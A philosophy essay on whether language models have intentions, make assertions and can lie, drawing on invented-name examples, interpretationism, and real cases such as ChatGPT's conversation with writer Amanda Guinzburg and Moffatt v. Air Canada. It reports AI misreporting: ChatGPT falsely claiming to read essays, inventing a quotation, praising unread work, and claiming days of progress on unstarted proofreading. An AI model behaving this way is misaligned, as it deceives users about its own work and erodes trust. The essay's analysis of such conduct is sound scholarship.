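Lederman and Mahowald's second example is a task they describe but did not run. A model makes a new picture out of typed characters, names parts of it and then describes the picture using those names. Suppose it draws a house with two chimneys and calls the taller one Zeb. Nobody can have referred to this chimney before the model drew it, whereas Robespierre appears in the training text under his own name. They expected models to manage the task, partly because earlier research had shown that models could label and change parts of pictures they had produced with code. Coding assistants now do something similar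 when they make up a name for a function and use it again hundreds of lines later.

### Do new names require intentions?

The argument from these examples to intentions has four premises:

1. "Marion Starlight" and "Zeb" refer to something.
2. They do not get their reference from earlier uses in the training text.
3. They do not get it from the intentions of the people who train, build, prompt or read the model.
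4. A new name that does not get its reference from other people's words or intentions gets it from an intention of whoever introduces it.

If all four are true, the model intended "Marion Starlight" to refer to Robespierre.

Lederman and Mahowald have some sympathy with people who reject the first premise and hold that most model text is meaningful but invented names are not. The drawback of this view is that some text that seems meaningful is meaningless. This drawback may be small, because "Marion Starlight" could work like the "X" in a riddle, where the reader guesses who fits the clues. But the clues don't fit Robespierre perfectly. Emmanuel Sieyès wrote the famous pamphlet on the third estate, and he outlived the Revolution by decades. If the name refers to Robespierre anyway, as Lucy's "Peano" refers to Peano despite her mistake, something other than the clues must connect it with him.

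The second premise holds if it is only about earlier uses of the invented name. But on Cappelen and Dever's account, a name can also refer to the main source of the information connected with it. Most of what ChatGPT wrote about Marion Starlight presumably came from texts about Robespierre, so their account correctly implies that the name refers to him, without requiring any intention and despite the mistake about the pamphlet. This is a serious problem for the fourth premise.

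In support of the third premise, Lederman and Mahowald consider four ways in which people's intentions might fix the reference:

- Raters: people who rank answers during training might tie the model's words to human purposes. But base models have not had this training and still seem to produce meaningful text, and Lederman and Mahowald guess that they could do the naming task well enough too.
- Makers: a very precise thermometer can report a temperature nobody has ever thought about, because its maker intended its numbers to stand for temperatures. But suppose two teams build the same model, one to measure how probable sentences are and the other to chat. It would be odd if only the second team's model produced meaningful text.
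- Users: the person who wrote the prompt may intend the new name to refer to whoever best fits the description. But the same prompt could reach the model by chance, from a program that generates random text, and the answer would still seem to be about Robespierre.
- Readers: perhaps text has the meaning that a reader would find in it. Lederman and Mahowald consider this the most promising option, but a reader would find the same meaning in marks that the wind made in sand.

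Wheeler, who relies on designers' intentions, could accept the result about the two teams, since the same metal disc may be a coin if a mint makes it and a toy if a toymaker does. The reply about users depends on a far-fetched accident, but there are more ordinary cases. The assistant that organises a conference might label three slow caterers "the Friday group" in its notes and use the label again a week later. A user who never reads the notes has no intention about whom the label refers to.

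The fourth premise follows Kripke, who held that anyone introducing a name must intend to use it for a particular thing. Pepp suggests that a simpler capacity may be enough. As Millière and Buckner explain her proposal, new names might depend on "basic reference", the capacity to have a particular object in mind without needing language or full beliefs and intentions. A model might have this capacity because of how it processes the prompt and its own earlier text.

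This fits the chimney quite well, because the picture already exists when the model names it. It is less clear whether ChatGPT had anyone in mind when it first produced "Marion Starlight". Suppose someone saved the conversation after the words "born in the 18th century" and had the program complete the description a hundred times. If nearly every version described Robespierre, the network was probably already in a state that made him the likely subject. If some versions described Mozart and others George Washington, the name referred to no one at first and came to refer to someone only as the description grew. Newer models that write out their reasoning before they answer can avoid this uncertainty by noting "Robespierre" first.

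A sceptic may say instead that the model is only imitating how people introduce names, since its training text contains many examples of people naming a thing and then using the name. But children also learn to name things from other people, so this explains where the ability came from, not what the new name refers to. A better sceptical argument is that "I'll call the taller chimney Zeb" consists of old words apart from the name, and if those words have derived meaning, they may be enough on their own to make "Zeb" the name of the chimney. A parrot that squawked the sentence wouldn't have named anything, but it also wouldn't go on to use "Zeb" correctly.

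Lederman and Mahowald regard the picture as the stronger of their two examples, but it is the easier one for a bibliotechnist to explain. A bibliotechnist can explain the chimney by the words that introduced its name. ChatGPT could not write "I'll call Robespierre Marion Starlight", because the prompt forbade it to reveal the name, so a bibliotechnist has to explain the Robespierre case by the source of the information instead. Intentions would explain both cases in the same way, which is some reason to take them seriously, though the examples don't force anyone to accept that models have them.

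### From good explanations to real intentions

According to interpretationism, a view associated with Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if crediting it with them explains its behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald judge such an explanation by its simplicity, the accuracy of its predictions, and the range of circumstances it covers, including ones that never arise. Explaining an apple's fall by its desire to reach the ground is about as simple as explaining it by gravity, but predicts much less accurately what apples do in other situations. Saying that somebody buys coffee because she wants it and believes the café sells it is accurate enough, and far simpler than describing every cell in her body.

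Crediting ChatGPT with intentions helps us predict what it will say. If it intends the invented name "Marion Starlight" to refer to Robespierre, we can predict that it will say Starlight came from Arras and trained as a lawyer. A calculation using all the network's weights would be more exact, but nobody could follow it. Lederman and Mahowald give another example, in which a user tells a model that Lu is a professor of French history. The model can then say that Lu teaches students, holds office hours and reads French, and the easiest way to predict these statements is to credit it with a belief about Lu's job.

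Interpretationism is a version of the functional conception of agency based on behaviour instead of internal organisation. On this view, agency doesn't require consciousness or great intelligence. Lederman and Mahowald point out that on many philosophical views even spiders and fish have beliefs and desires, so the kind of agency at issue may be very limited.

An interpretationist also doesn't need the four premises about names. She can infer the intention from ChatGPT's behaviour without first deciding whether "Marion Starlight" refers to anyone. So the argument about names mainly matters to people who are undecided about interpretationism.

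### Frankish's puzzle about communicative desires

Even if ChatGPT intends a name to refer to Robespierre, it may not want to tell anyone anything. In *What are large language models doing?*, Frankish (2024) starts from assumptions as favourable to chatbots as possible. He distinguishes deep theories, on which beliefs and desires are internal states that cause behaviour, from shallow theories, on which they are patterns in what a system is disposed to do. He adopts a shallow theory, Dennett's, and applies it to ChatGPT 3.5.

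Frankish asked ChatGPT where the novelist Honoré de Balzac got married, and it named Berdychiv, in Ukraine. It also said that Balzac was not in Rome on his wedding day and that his bride was in Berdychiv too. When Frankish described a woman who wanted to visit the town where Balzac was married, it gave Berdychiv as her destination. He thinks nobody could have predicted these answers without crediting ChatGPT with the belief that Balzac was married there.

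Beliefs alone don't lead anyone to speak. People usually say things because they want to inform, warn or persuade somebody. On Dennett's method, we should credit a system with the desires it ought to have, given its needs, and Frankish sees no need that ChatGPT would satisfy by informing him. So it is implausible that ChatGPT wants to communicate. But denying this desire is also awkward, because we can predict ChatGPT's answers only by treating it as a system that says things for reasons, and without any wish to communicate it seems to have no reason to say anything.

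Frankish compares ChatGPT to a chess computer, whose moves we can predict by supposing that it wants to play chess, though it doesn't enjoy winning. He proposes that ChatGPT wants only to play the "chat game", in which a single player receives text and must respond in a way that people would find cooperative, which roughly means being informative, truthful, relevant and clear. On this view, ChatGPT said that Balzac was married in Berdychiv because it believed this and believed that saying so was a good move, but it didn't assert anything to Frankish or advise Sally.

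The same account works for the name Marion Starlight. Using it consistently for Robespierre is a good move, so ChatGPT could intend to use it that way without intending anyone to believe anything about him. The argument from new names therefore supports crediting ChatGPT with intentions to refer, but not with the communicative intentions that Grice required for speaker meaning.

The chat game is less convincing as an account of newer systems. Frankish argues that people are not just playing it, because their words are connected with a great deal of other behaviour. The conference assistant's words are connected with other behaviour too. It tells a caterer that there will be sixty guests, waits for a price and pays a deposit. If the caterer replies with a price for sixteen, it corrects him. The simplest way to predict all this is to suppose that it wants him to know the number. Frankish could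 reply that the assistant still has no needs of its own. But a chess computer has no need to play chess either, and he credits it with a desire to play because this helps to predict its moves.

### Three objections to interpretationism

DeVita objects in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?* that this kind of theory credits too many artificial systems with mental states. The usual example is again the thermostat. Frankish, like Dennett, accepts that a thermostat may count as a very simple system with beliefs and desires, but he adds two restrictions: we should attribute beliefs only if this gives us predictions we couldn't easily get another way, and the beliefs we attribute should be no more specific than the behaviour requires. A thermostat can't distinguish rooms from anything else, so it has no beliefs about rooms. Frankish also thinks we can draw only an arbitrary line between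 systems that really have beliefs and those we merely find it convenient to treat as if they did. If he is right, then, as with Dung's dimensions, simply calling ChatGPT an agent tells us little.

Another objection is that interpretationism ignores how a system produces its behaviour. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that could hold any intelligent conversation by storing every possible exchange and looking up a matching reply. Crediting it with beliefs would predict its replies well, but most people would deny that it had any. Millière and Buckner point out that language models differ from this machine because they produce text that isn't in their training data and can memorise only a limited amount. But interpretationism still has the implausible implication that Block's machine has beliefs.

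A natural remedy is to require the right internal states as well as the right behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, consider both internal representations and dispositions to act, and find that models satisfy key conditions from several theories of representation. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* discusses Herrmann and Levinstein's proposed conditions for counting an internal state as a belief. For instance, the state should generally be accurate and fit together with the system's other beliefs. According to Millière and Buckner, the proposal also requires that the same method of reading the state work across different subjects and that the model use the state in producing its output. They report that current methods fail to meet this standard. In one study, programs trained to detect whether a model represented a statement as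 true did worse than chance on the negations of those statements. This shows a weakness in the detectors, but not that the models have no beliefs.

The third objection is that models contradict themselves. In another of his trials, Frankish got the answer that Balzac was married in Paris. Lederman and Mahowald reply that some mistakes are compatible with having beliefs. If a model states without evidence that Lu teaches at Harvard, we may still predict that it will place Lu's office in Cambridge. But if its other answers about Lu were wildly inconsistent, crediting it with beliefs about Lu would no longer help us predict much. If this happened on every subject, an interpretationist would conclude that the model had no beliefs at all. People are inconsistent too, but they don't usually change their answer each time someone starts a new conversation. It is less puzzling that models do this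 if separate conversations involve different believers.

### The model, the conversation or the character

If a user opens a new chat and asks who Marion Starlight is, ChatGPT won't know, unless some memory feature has carried over notes from the earlier chat. The same network with the same weights is running in both, so the intention to use this name for Robespierre can't belong to the network in general. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, review several candidates for the entity that has a chatbot's beliefs and intentions, if anything does:

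- The model is the network with its weights, considered apart from any particular use. It doesn't change during a conversation, and it behaves very differently in different contexts.
- A physical instance is a piece of hardware running the model. But a company may process one message in New York and the next in Texas, and one machine may handle many conversations at once.
- A virtual instance is the model as it runs in a single conversation, whatever hardware does the work.
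- A thread is a series of virtual instances that take over a conversation from one another, for example when a service switches to a different model halfway through.

Beckmann and Butlin report that Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman (2025) approach the question as interpretationists. They look for entities whose behaviour we can predict by crediting them with coherent and fairly simple sets of beliefs and desires, without dividing the system too finely. The model as a whole fails this test because no such set fits everything it does.

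In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that we talk to virtual entities tied to the memory of a conversation. He describes them as "quasi-agents" with "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires". A system has a quasi-belief if we can interpret its behaviour as showing that belief, whether or not it has a real one. Someone with a demanding conception of agency can therefore agree that ChatGPT quasi-intends "Marion Starlight" to refer to Robespierre. But the quasi-intention doesn't satisfy the fourth premise if a new name requires a real intention.

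Chalmers's threads let one speaker continue through a change of model, but the name can be passed on without a continuing speaker. If a second model took over, read the conversation and kept writing about Marion Starlight, it could inherit the name from the first model, much as Lucy inherited "Peano" from a webpage.

According to Beckmann and Butlin, Jonathan Birch denies that any speaker lasts through a conversation. Each token requires a separate run of the network, and Birch holds that only the transcript and the weights connect one run with the next. Beckmann and Butlin reply that attention carries much richer information forward. In Llama 3 70B, the run at token 101 can draw on 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 connections to earlier tokens, each carrying 128 numbers. Birch could answer that the network could recalculate all of this from the transcript. But the network normally uses the stored results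 of its earlier runs, and these actual connections are the ones Beckmann and Butlin consider important.

The intention might also belong to a character. Shanahan (2024), in *Simulacra as conscious exotica*, discusses the idea that these systems "merely" role-play. Someone who accepts this could say that ChatGPT plays a helpful assistant who intends "Marion Starlight" to refer to Robespierre, just as an actor may play a doctor who intends to cure a patient. The actor also has intentions of his own, such as keeping his job, but it is unclear whether ChatGPT does.

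What a model says about itself can depend on the character it is playing. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), researchers gave Llama 3.3 70B role-play prompts and then asked it what it was. In one exchange, it said it was a language model but also an engineer. When the researchers altered its internal activity to move it away from its usual assistant character, it denied being a language model. Beckmann and Butlin think such characters can be stable enough, within one conversation or across many, to be serious candidates for having beliefs and intentions. They cite models that, after training on insecure code, behaved like a broadly "evil" character on unrelated subjects too.

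The conversation is a better candidate than the character for having the intention behind an invented name. Suppose a user asks ChatGPT to play a pirate, and the pirate calls Robespierre "Marion Starlight". If she then tells it to stop playing and asks whom the pirate meant, the ordinary assistant can tell her, so the link between the name and Robespierre remains after the role-play ends.

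## "I am actually reading them": ChatGPT's false statements to a writer about her essays

Most of what ChatGPT wrote about "Marion Starlight" was true of Robespierre, but much less of what it told the writer Amanda Guinzburg about her essays was true. She had asked it to help her choose which of them to link in a letter to a literary agent. On 1 June 2025 she published unedited screenshots of the conversation in *Diabolus Ex Machina* (Guinzburg, 2025), which compares it to an episode of the dystopian television series *Black Mirror*.

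In Stone and Stojnić's account, ChatGPT offered to pick out Guinzburg's strongest essays. When she asked how it would know, it answered that it would read them "the same way an editor or agent would". She sent a link to an essay on Medium, and it called the essay stunning. Later she noticed that its comments on another essay hadn't mentioned Madonna or Instagram, and asked whether it was actually reading them. ChatGPT replied, "I am actually reading them—every word," and added that a line about Instagram as "a collective adolescent breakdown" had stuck with it, though Guinzburg had written no such line.

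ChatGPT then told her she was right to be frustrated and that it owed her an honest answer. It said it could usually read posts on Medium but had failed to open an essay on Substack, another publishing site. This was also misleading, because it hadn't read the Medium essays either. Whether ChatGPT literally "said", "told" or "admitted" anything is part of the dispute, but the conversation is hard to describe without such verbs.

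In *Nilay Patel reports a hallucinated ChatGPT summary of his own article*, Willison describes an earlier case of the same fault. In 2024, Patel, the editor of the technology site The Verge, gave ChatGPT a link to an article he had written. The Verge blocked ChatGPT from opening its pages, and ChatGPT made up a summary.

### Meaning that readers supply

Emily Bender and her colleagues say chatbot text creates an illusion of meaning because people can't help reading text in their own language as a message from somebody who is accountable for it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye explain how such an illusion might work by imagining an ant whose trail in the sand happens to look like the sentence "A bat is stuck in the window." If someone named Sita finds the trail, she will naturally take it to be about an animal or about sports equipment, depending on which comes to mind. In effect, she pretends that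 a competent English speaker wrote it, though if asked, she will agree that the trail itself means nothing.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye call the meaning that Sita supplies "ersatz meaning", and they think chatbot outputs have no other kind. The outputs can still be useful. When a chatbot answers a question about flying mammals by mentioning bats, we learn something if we take "bat" to mean the animal, but the answer is obviously false if we take it to mean sports equipment. They advise us to choose the interpretation from which we are likely to learn the most. They say we can't misunderstand the chatbot by doing this, because it didn't mean anything.

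This advice is harder to apply to Guinzburg's conversation. "I am actually reading them" was false in its ordinary English meaning. A reader who only wanted true beliefs might do better to take it to mean that the program was responding to Guinzburg's messages. But she found out what was wrong because she gave ChatGPT's sentences their ordinary meaning and compared them with her essays. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could say that readers learn most in the long run if they always read the sentences this way, since it lets them catch mistakes. That policy is sensible but awkward for a critic, because Guinzburg can't say that ChatGPT's sentence was false, only that it would have been false if a person had written it.

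### A game of make-believe

Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, agrees that chatbots' outputs are literally meaningless but denies that people who treat them as meaningful must be confused. He draws on the philosopher Kendall Walton's theory of make-believe. When children pretend that the floor is lava, the floor is a prop, an object whose real features help determine what the players should imagine. A prop doesn't have to be made for the purpose. An actor could use a banana as the dagger that stabs Caesar. Walton also imagined cracks in a rock that happened to spell out a story about three bears. People could enjoy the story, and even cry over it, while knowing that nobody wrote it.

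Mallory thinks a chatbot's text is a prop in a game in which a fictional character is speaking. One example is ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning users' statements into questions. Its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, was startled when his secretary, who had watched him work on it for months, asked him to leave the room while she typed. He concluded that even short exposure to such a program could cause delusional thinking in normal people. Mallory thinks the secretary was more like someone who cries at a death on stage. If she had believed the program was an intelligent being, she would presumably also have believed she was among the first people to meet a new form of life, and she might have worried about anyone switching the computer off at night.

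People can also use make-believe to learn about the real world. Someone who says the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot wants her hearer to imagine a boot so that he can find the town. Mallory thinks we use calculators and chatbots in a similar way. On this view, "Siri says that the film is on at 8pm" is literally false, because Siri doesn't say anything, but still a good way to tell a friend when the film starts.

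Guinzburg may never have thought that ChatGPT was a person. She was mistaken about whether the program had opened her links, and people can make that sort of mistake about any machine. Mallory's theory can also explain why it is natural to say that ChatGPT lied. Because the Sherlock Holmes stories are about the real Baker Street, it is true in the fiction that Holmes lived near Regent's Park, even if Conan Doyle never mentioned it. Similarly, because the program had not retrieved the essays, it was true in the game that the character hadn't read them.

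It is harder to treat Guinzburg's question as part of a game. A child who starts to worry that the floor is really hot stops playing and asks. Guinzburg seems to have done the same when she asked whether ChatGPT was *actually* reading her essays, and she wanted a true answer about the software. Mallory might compare her to someone who uses a calculator to get a true answer, but a calculator gives answers about arithmetic, not about itself. Mallory also accepts that some users are mistaken, such as people who argue with a Twitter bot they think is human. Perhaps Guinzburg was partly pretending and partly mistaken. In that case, make-believe explains how she could talk to ChatGPT at all, but not why she believed what it told her about the essays.

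### Going the whole hog

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, reject the idea that only readers supply the meaning. They hold that ChatGPT really does understand questions, make assertions and give advice, and that it has beliefs, desires and plans. Their argument has two premises:

1. We can observe that ChatGPT understands our questions, answers them, makes suggestions and corrects its mistakes.
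2. These abilities are connected with others. Anything that reliably answers questions on a subject knows about the subject, and anything that knows things has beliefs. Answering is an action, actions have intentions behind them, and anything with intentions has goals.

Cappelen and Dever treat these connections as evidence of belief or intention, not as definitions of them. If we find Jones standing over a corpse with a knife, we have good evidence that he is the murderer, but he could be innocent. Similarly, they think a thought experiment about a mindless system that talks just as we do shows only that our evidence could be misleading, which we already knew. So they are not functionalists. They think ChatGPT has genuine mental states, a conclusion that would satisfy many people with a demanding conception of agency. It would not satisfy those who require consciousness, because Cappelen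 and Dever set that question aside.

They support the first premise by arguing that people detect minds correctly well over 99% of the time. We hardly ever talk to someone for a while and then discover that he has no mind, or treat a refrigerator as if it had one. ELIZA, they say, fooled people briefly at most. But these are mostly easy cases, and we can't infer from our success with people and refrigerators how well we judge something that is unlike either but has learned from an enormous amount of human writing.

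Cappelen and Dever's argument starts from what they say we can observe ChatGPT doing, such as reading over a user's work and suggesting improvements. The beginning of Guinzburg's conversation looked just like this, although ChatGPT hadn't read anything. This shows that a user can be wrong about what she seems to observe ChatGPT doing. One absurd conversation doesn't refute their view, and they rightly warn against concluding from bad performance that a system has no mind, since children also make things up.

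If they are right about ChatGPT, it also had some intention when it told Guinzburg that it was reading every word, though it is not clear what that intention was. Someone who wanted to deceive her would probably not have invented quotations from her own essays, because she was the person most likely to notice. A wish to please her fits the conversation better, but so does a trained tendency to produce text that people rate highly, which would not require any intention.

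This adds to Stone and Stojnić's complaint that Cappelen and Dever don't explain what a communicative intention in ChatGPT could be, or what Grice and his followers got wrong about such intentions. Cappelen and Dever can fairly say that we credit one another with intentions without knowing how brains produce them. But we can usually find out what a person intended from the rest of her behaviour, and ChatGPT's behaviour here fits several explanations. Their argument would give us a reason to believe that ChatGPT had an intention, but it wouldn't establish whether it was the kind that Grice required for speaker meaning.

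### How words are selected and passed on

Stone and Stojnić want to say that ChatGPT's sentences were false without crediting it with a mind. They first ask what makes a sound or a string of letters a particular word. Its form can't settle this, because "capital" and "Capitol" sound alike, and a gust of wind might make the same sound as "Spain". They argue that slips of the tongue, like the quiz contestant's, show that the speaker's intention can't settle it either. Psychologists describe speaking roughly like this:

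1. The speaker has a message in mind and focuses on one concept in it, such as that of a tennis racket.
2. The concept activates the entry for "racket" in her mental lexicon, her store of words. The activation spreads to related entries, such as "bat".
3. The most active entry is the one that shapes what she says. This step is lexical selection.
4. Further steps supply the right grammatical form, then the sounds, and finally the movements of her mouth.

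A speaker can make a mistake when selecting a word or when ordering sounds. She says "tennis bat" instead of "tennis racket" if the entry for "bat" is the most active, and this also makes "bat" the word she has really produced. If she selects the right words but mixes up their sounds, "big feet" may come out as "fig beet".

Stone and Stojnić also hold that my word "racket" is the same as yours only if our entries go back, through a chain of people who learned the word from others, to the same occasion when someone coined it. The word for sports equipment goes back through French to an Arabic word for the palm of the hand, while the word for a noise began in Middle English as an imitation of a sound. A person who knows only the first may be puzzled when someone tells her to "cut the racket", and has to work out that this is a different word. Similarly, on this account, the owner of Kripke's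 aardvark has coined a new name with the same spelling as an old one, rather than giving the old name a new reference.

Stone and Stojnić think language models meet both conditions. A model acquires its words from human texts, and its internal states select one word instead of another when it produces a sentence. An ant or a wave that leaves marks in the sand doesn't select any words, so the marks mean nothing, even if they look like English.

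An English word has its usual meaning when a system produces it. A pronoun like "them" also needs something to refer to, and Stone and Stojnić think the rules of conversation provide it. They describe a running record that ranks the people and things under discussion by prominence. Each part of a sentence can change the ranking, and a pronoun refers to the highest-ranked candidate that fits it.

The connections between sentences affect this ranking. If someone says, "John took a train from Paris to Istanbul. He has family there," we understand that he went because of his family. If the second sentence is "He likes spinach," we look for an explanation and can't find one. ChatGPT's replies to Guinzburg were connected in the right way, because they answered her questions, gave reasons and withdrew earlier claims. So "them" in "I am actually reading them" referred to her essays.

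### The doctor's text message

To show that this view applies to people as well as chatbots, Stone and Stojnić imagine another mistake by Dr. X, the doctor with the stopped watch. He writes a text to his child, "Don't forget the test at 4pm," but accidentally sends it to the nurse. If the nurse gives a patient a test at four, she can say that she was following the doctor's instructions. She was wrong about what Dr. X meant, but it would be bizarre to tell her that the message had no meaning and she had only imagined one.

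This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that a message means only what its sender wants to tell its recipient. But Dr. X did choose his words to tell somebody something. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can say that his message got its meaning from this intention and kept it when it went to the wrong person, as a photocopy of a book keeps the meaning of the original. Slips of the tongue have the same limitation, since the speaker at least intends to speak English. These cases show that words can mean something other than what the speaker had in mind, but not that they would mean anything if nobody had intended to say something with them on that occasion.

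Stone and Stojnić have another argument, which doesn't depend on human mistakes. They imagine three systems that could have produced the same conversation with Guinzburg:

- A crowd of hidden human workers, or a very fast demon with a human mind, writes the replies with ordinary communicative intentions.
- A simple program finds relevant passages of text and joins them together by mechanical paraphrase.
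- A neural network calculates the replies, as ChatGPT does.

Guinzburg would see the same words on her screen in all three cases. Stone and Stojnić think the words would also mean the same thing, so "I am actually reading them" would be false each time. Someone who thinks that meaning requires intentions has to say that the workers' sentence would be false and the simple program's perhaps meaningless. They can't say which is true of ChatGPT's sentence until we know whether ChatGPT has a mind.

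Hattiangadi and Schoubye are unlikely to find this persuasive, because an ant's trail can also look the same as a sentence a person wrote. Stone and Stojnić have to explain why the ant is different, and they do so with lexical selection. So their account depends on whether selection in a network is enough like selection in a person. The experiments with "suit" give some evidence that it is, but they don't show that selection alone is enough for meaning, a philosophical claim that no experiment on a network could establish.

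If Stone and Stojnić are right, "I am actually reading them" was false on any conception of agency, because neither the network, the conversation nor a character, whichever "I" referred to, had received the text of the essays. The case would be less simple with a newer system that does open links, processes every word of an essay and can answer detailed questions about it. Someone with a functional conception of agency may well count this as reading, while someone with a demanding conception may not, because people read with understanding and connect what they read with their own lives. Stone and Stojnić doubt that a chatbot's calculations could ever amount to reading the way an editor does.

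### False, invented, flattering or dishonest?

Guinzburg's readers can make several criticisms of ChatGPT, and these don't all require the same kind of meaning. Calling a sentence false requires sentence meaning but not speaker meaning, as the quiz contestant's remark about rats shows. A sceptic about chatbot meaning can avoid calling the text false and say instead that it tends to give readers false beliefs. This is a slightly different criticism, because a true sentence can also give false beliefs to a reader who misunderstands it. Stone and Stojnić add that if we talk about chatbots this way, it is hard to see why we shouldn't talk about people the same way, and then all meaning would depend on the interpreter.

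The invented quotation is a mixed case because identifying it depends only partly on what words mean. Guinzburg could find out that the phrase "a collective adolescent breakdown" wasn't in her essay by searching for it, without knowing what it meant. A string of random letters wouldn't be in her essay either, but nobody would call it an invented quotation. The phrase was a false quotation because ChatGPT's other words meant that she had written it, whether or not ChatGPT intended to make anything up.

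Calling an essay stunning normally expresses the speaker's own opinion and implies that she has read it. It would be odd to say, "Your essay is stunning, but I haven't seen it." AI researchers call this kind of output sycophancy, meaning that it fits a user's wishes at the expense of accuracy. According to Stone and Stojnić, Sharma and colleagues found that many chatbots give more positive feedback on things a user is invested in, and often abandon a correct answer when the user challenges it. Measuring this requires knowing what the chatbot's sentences mean, but not what the chatbot is trying to do. But a person who flatters usually wants something, and if the word "flattery" implies such an aim, only a system with intentions can flatter.

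Stone and Stojnić also object to the praise on grounds that don't depend on whether it was true. Without being asked, ChatGPT offered to write a paragraph of the letter for Guinzburg. They regard this as an attempt to keep her talking, and compare it with other designs that encourage compulsive use of technology. Even if a better system could judge essays and did find hers stunning, they argue, over-the-top praise from it would still be objectionable, because it would lead her to overestimate the tool and rely on it too much. This criticism concerns the design and its effects, so it doesn't require speaker meaning, though the words have to look like praise to the reader.

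Lying requires something like speaker meaning, since a liar wants someone to believe what she thinks is false. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *LLMs*, describes Guinzburg's conversation as one lie after another, but adds that language models don't really lie because they don't really have intentions. The philosopher Bernard Williams, whom Mallory discusses, thought that even honest assertion requires the ability to decide whether to say what one believes. On a functional conception, we would need to know more than the screenshots show about what was happening inside ChatGPT. If it had a working internal record that the links had not opened, and wrote the opposite to please Guinzburg, that would be at least close to lying. If nothing inside it kept track of whether it had opened them, it was making things up.

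### What would the apology require?

By the end of the conversation, ChatGPT was calling itself "careless and dishonest". Marcus rejects this description too, because he thinks ChatGPT was only putting words together in a way that suited the context. If he is right, and the words had their ordinary meaning, then the confession contained another false statement, because ChatGPT couldn't have been dishonest without intentions.

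Other users have received similar confessions. *Is Your New Proofreader Out To Destroy Humankind?* (Blackbird Writers) describes asking ChatGPT to check the punctuation in two novels for children. ChatGPT said this would take several hours, then kept asking for more time over the next three days. When asked if it was being honest, it admitted that it hadn't started, apologised, and expressed regret and shame. *ChatGPT promised to help her find her soulmate. Then it betrayed her* (Jerz, 2026) quotes a conversation between ChatGPT and a user called Small, who had twice gone to meet someone who never came. ChatGPT agreed that it had broken her heart and wrote, "I led you there twice."

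Parts of these apologies were true. ChatGPT had led Small there twice, and it never saw the lines about Madonna and Instagram in Guinzburg's essay. But apologising takes more than admitting a fact. Someone who apologises also accepts blame, so she has to be able to answer for what she did. This requirement is a difficulty for chatbot assertions as well. She doesn't have to feel sorry, though. A politician who apologises only to save his career has still apologised, but not sincerely.

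A sincere apology also requires regret. On a demanding conception, regret may require feelings, or at least something the speaker cares about. ChatGPT had nothing to lose when Guinzburg became angry, and if it has no feelings, any statement that it feels ashamed is false. Someone who accepts Mallory's view can say that the character in the game apologised and was ashamed. That might make the conversation more pleasant, but it would give Guinzburg no reason to trust the program with her next essay.

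On a functional conception, regret could be an internal state that results from recognising a mistake and makes the system act differently afterwards. ChatGPT's behaviour towards Guinzburg is poor evidence of such a state, because its "honest" explanation implied that it had read the essays on Medium. In the proofreading case, ChatGPT did finish the job less than five minutes after apologising, but the author had also told it to do the work immediately, which is enough to explain why it did.

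The apology would be more convincing if ChatGPT then told Guinzburg, without being asked, that it couldn't open the next link. Even that would show a change only within one conversation. If ChatGPT kept no record of the conversation, it could make the same mistake with another writer the next day. Its developers could train a new version to admit when a link doesn't open, but then the developers, rather than ChatGPT, would have learned from the mistake.

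## Air Canada's chatbot and the refund rule: who asserts and who answers for it

Like Guinzburg, who lost some time by believing ChatGPT, Jake Moffatt believed a chatbot on Air Canada's website. He lost several hundred dollars and asked the Civil Resolution Tribunal to make the airline pay (*Moffatt v. Air Canada*, 2024).

Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, while booking a flight from Vancouver to Toronto on Air Canada's website, Moffatt asked the chatbot about bereavement fares, reduced fares for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could still apply "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued". Its answer linked to a page with the opposite rule, which excluded requests made after the trip. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied within a week. In February 2023,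 an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed out the link, and the two sides could not agree on a refund.

Air Canada told the tribunal, which decides small claims in British Columbia, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to imply that the chatbot was, in his words, a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and he called the argument "a remarkable submission". He replied that the chatbot was just part of the website, and that the airline was responsible for all the information there, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot.

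Moffatt won by proving negligent misrepresentation, which required showing that the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care, that its representation was untrue or misleading, that it made the representation negligently, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Rivers didn't have to decide whether the chatbot intended anything. He awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

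Air Canada did not tell the tribunal how its chatbot worked, so it may not have been a language model. The conversation took place almost three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when many customer-service chatbots only selected replies that people had written in advance. If this one did too, the case is about poorly edited website text that people wrote. Barry Sookman's legal commentary *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) describes the decision as an incremental step because earlier law had dealt with people's liability for their pre-programmed tools. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to a mailing list for lawyers, Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis.

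Now suppose an airline uses a current language model, and the model gives a customer the same false rule even though nobody at the airline wrote it. The customer loses just as much money, but it is no longer obvious that anyone has asserted that she can apply within 90 days.

### Something to lose

Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, argue that an entity can make assertions only if its outputs have descriptive functions and the agents it deals with can sanction it.

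An output has a descriptive function if it is supposed to be true or informative. Williams and Bayne (2024) explain in *Chatting with Bots* that the text of a base model may have only the function of being statistically probable. Developers can change this by training the model further for correctness. The airline's model would probably meet this condition, since the airline uses it to inform customers, and its false answer would be a failure to do its job. This is a functional condition because it concerns what the output is for, and a system can meet it without beliefs or consciousness.

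The other condition comes from the idea that assertion is a social practice with norms. For sanctions to be possible, three things must be true:

- People keep track of the speaker's credibility.
- The speaker is sensitive to the fact that they do.
- Losing credibility is bad for the speaker.

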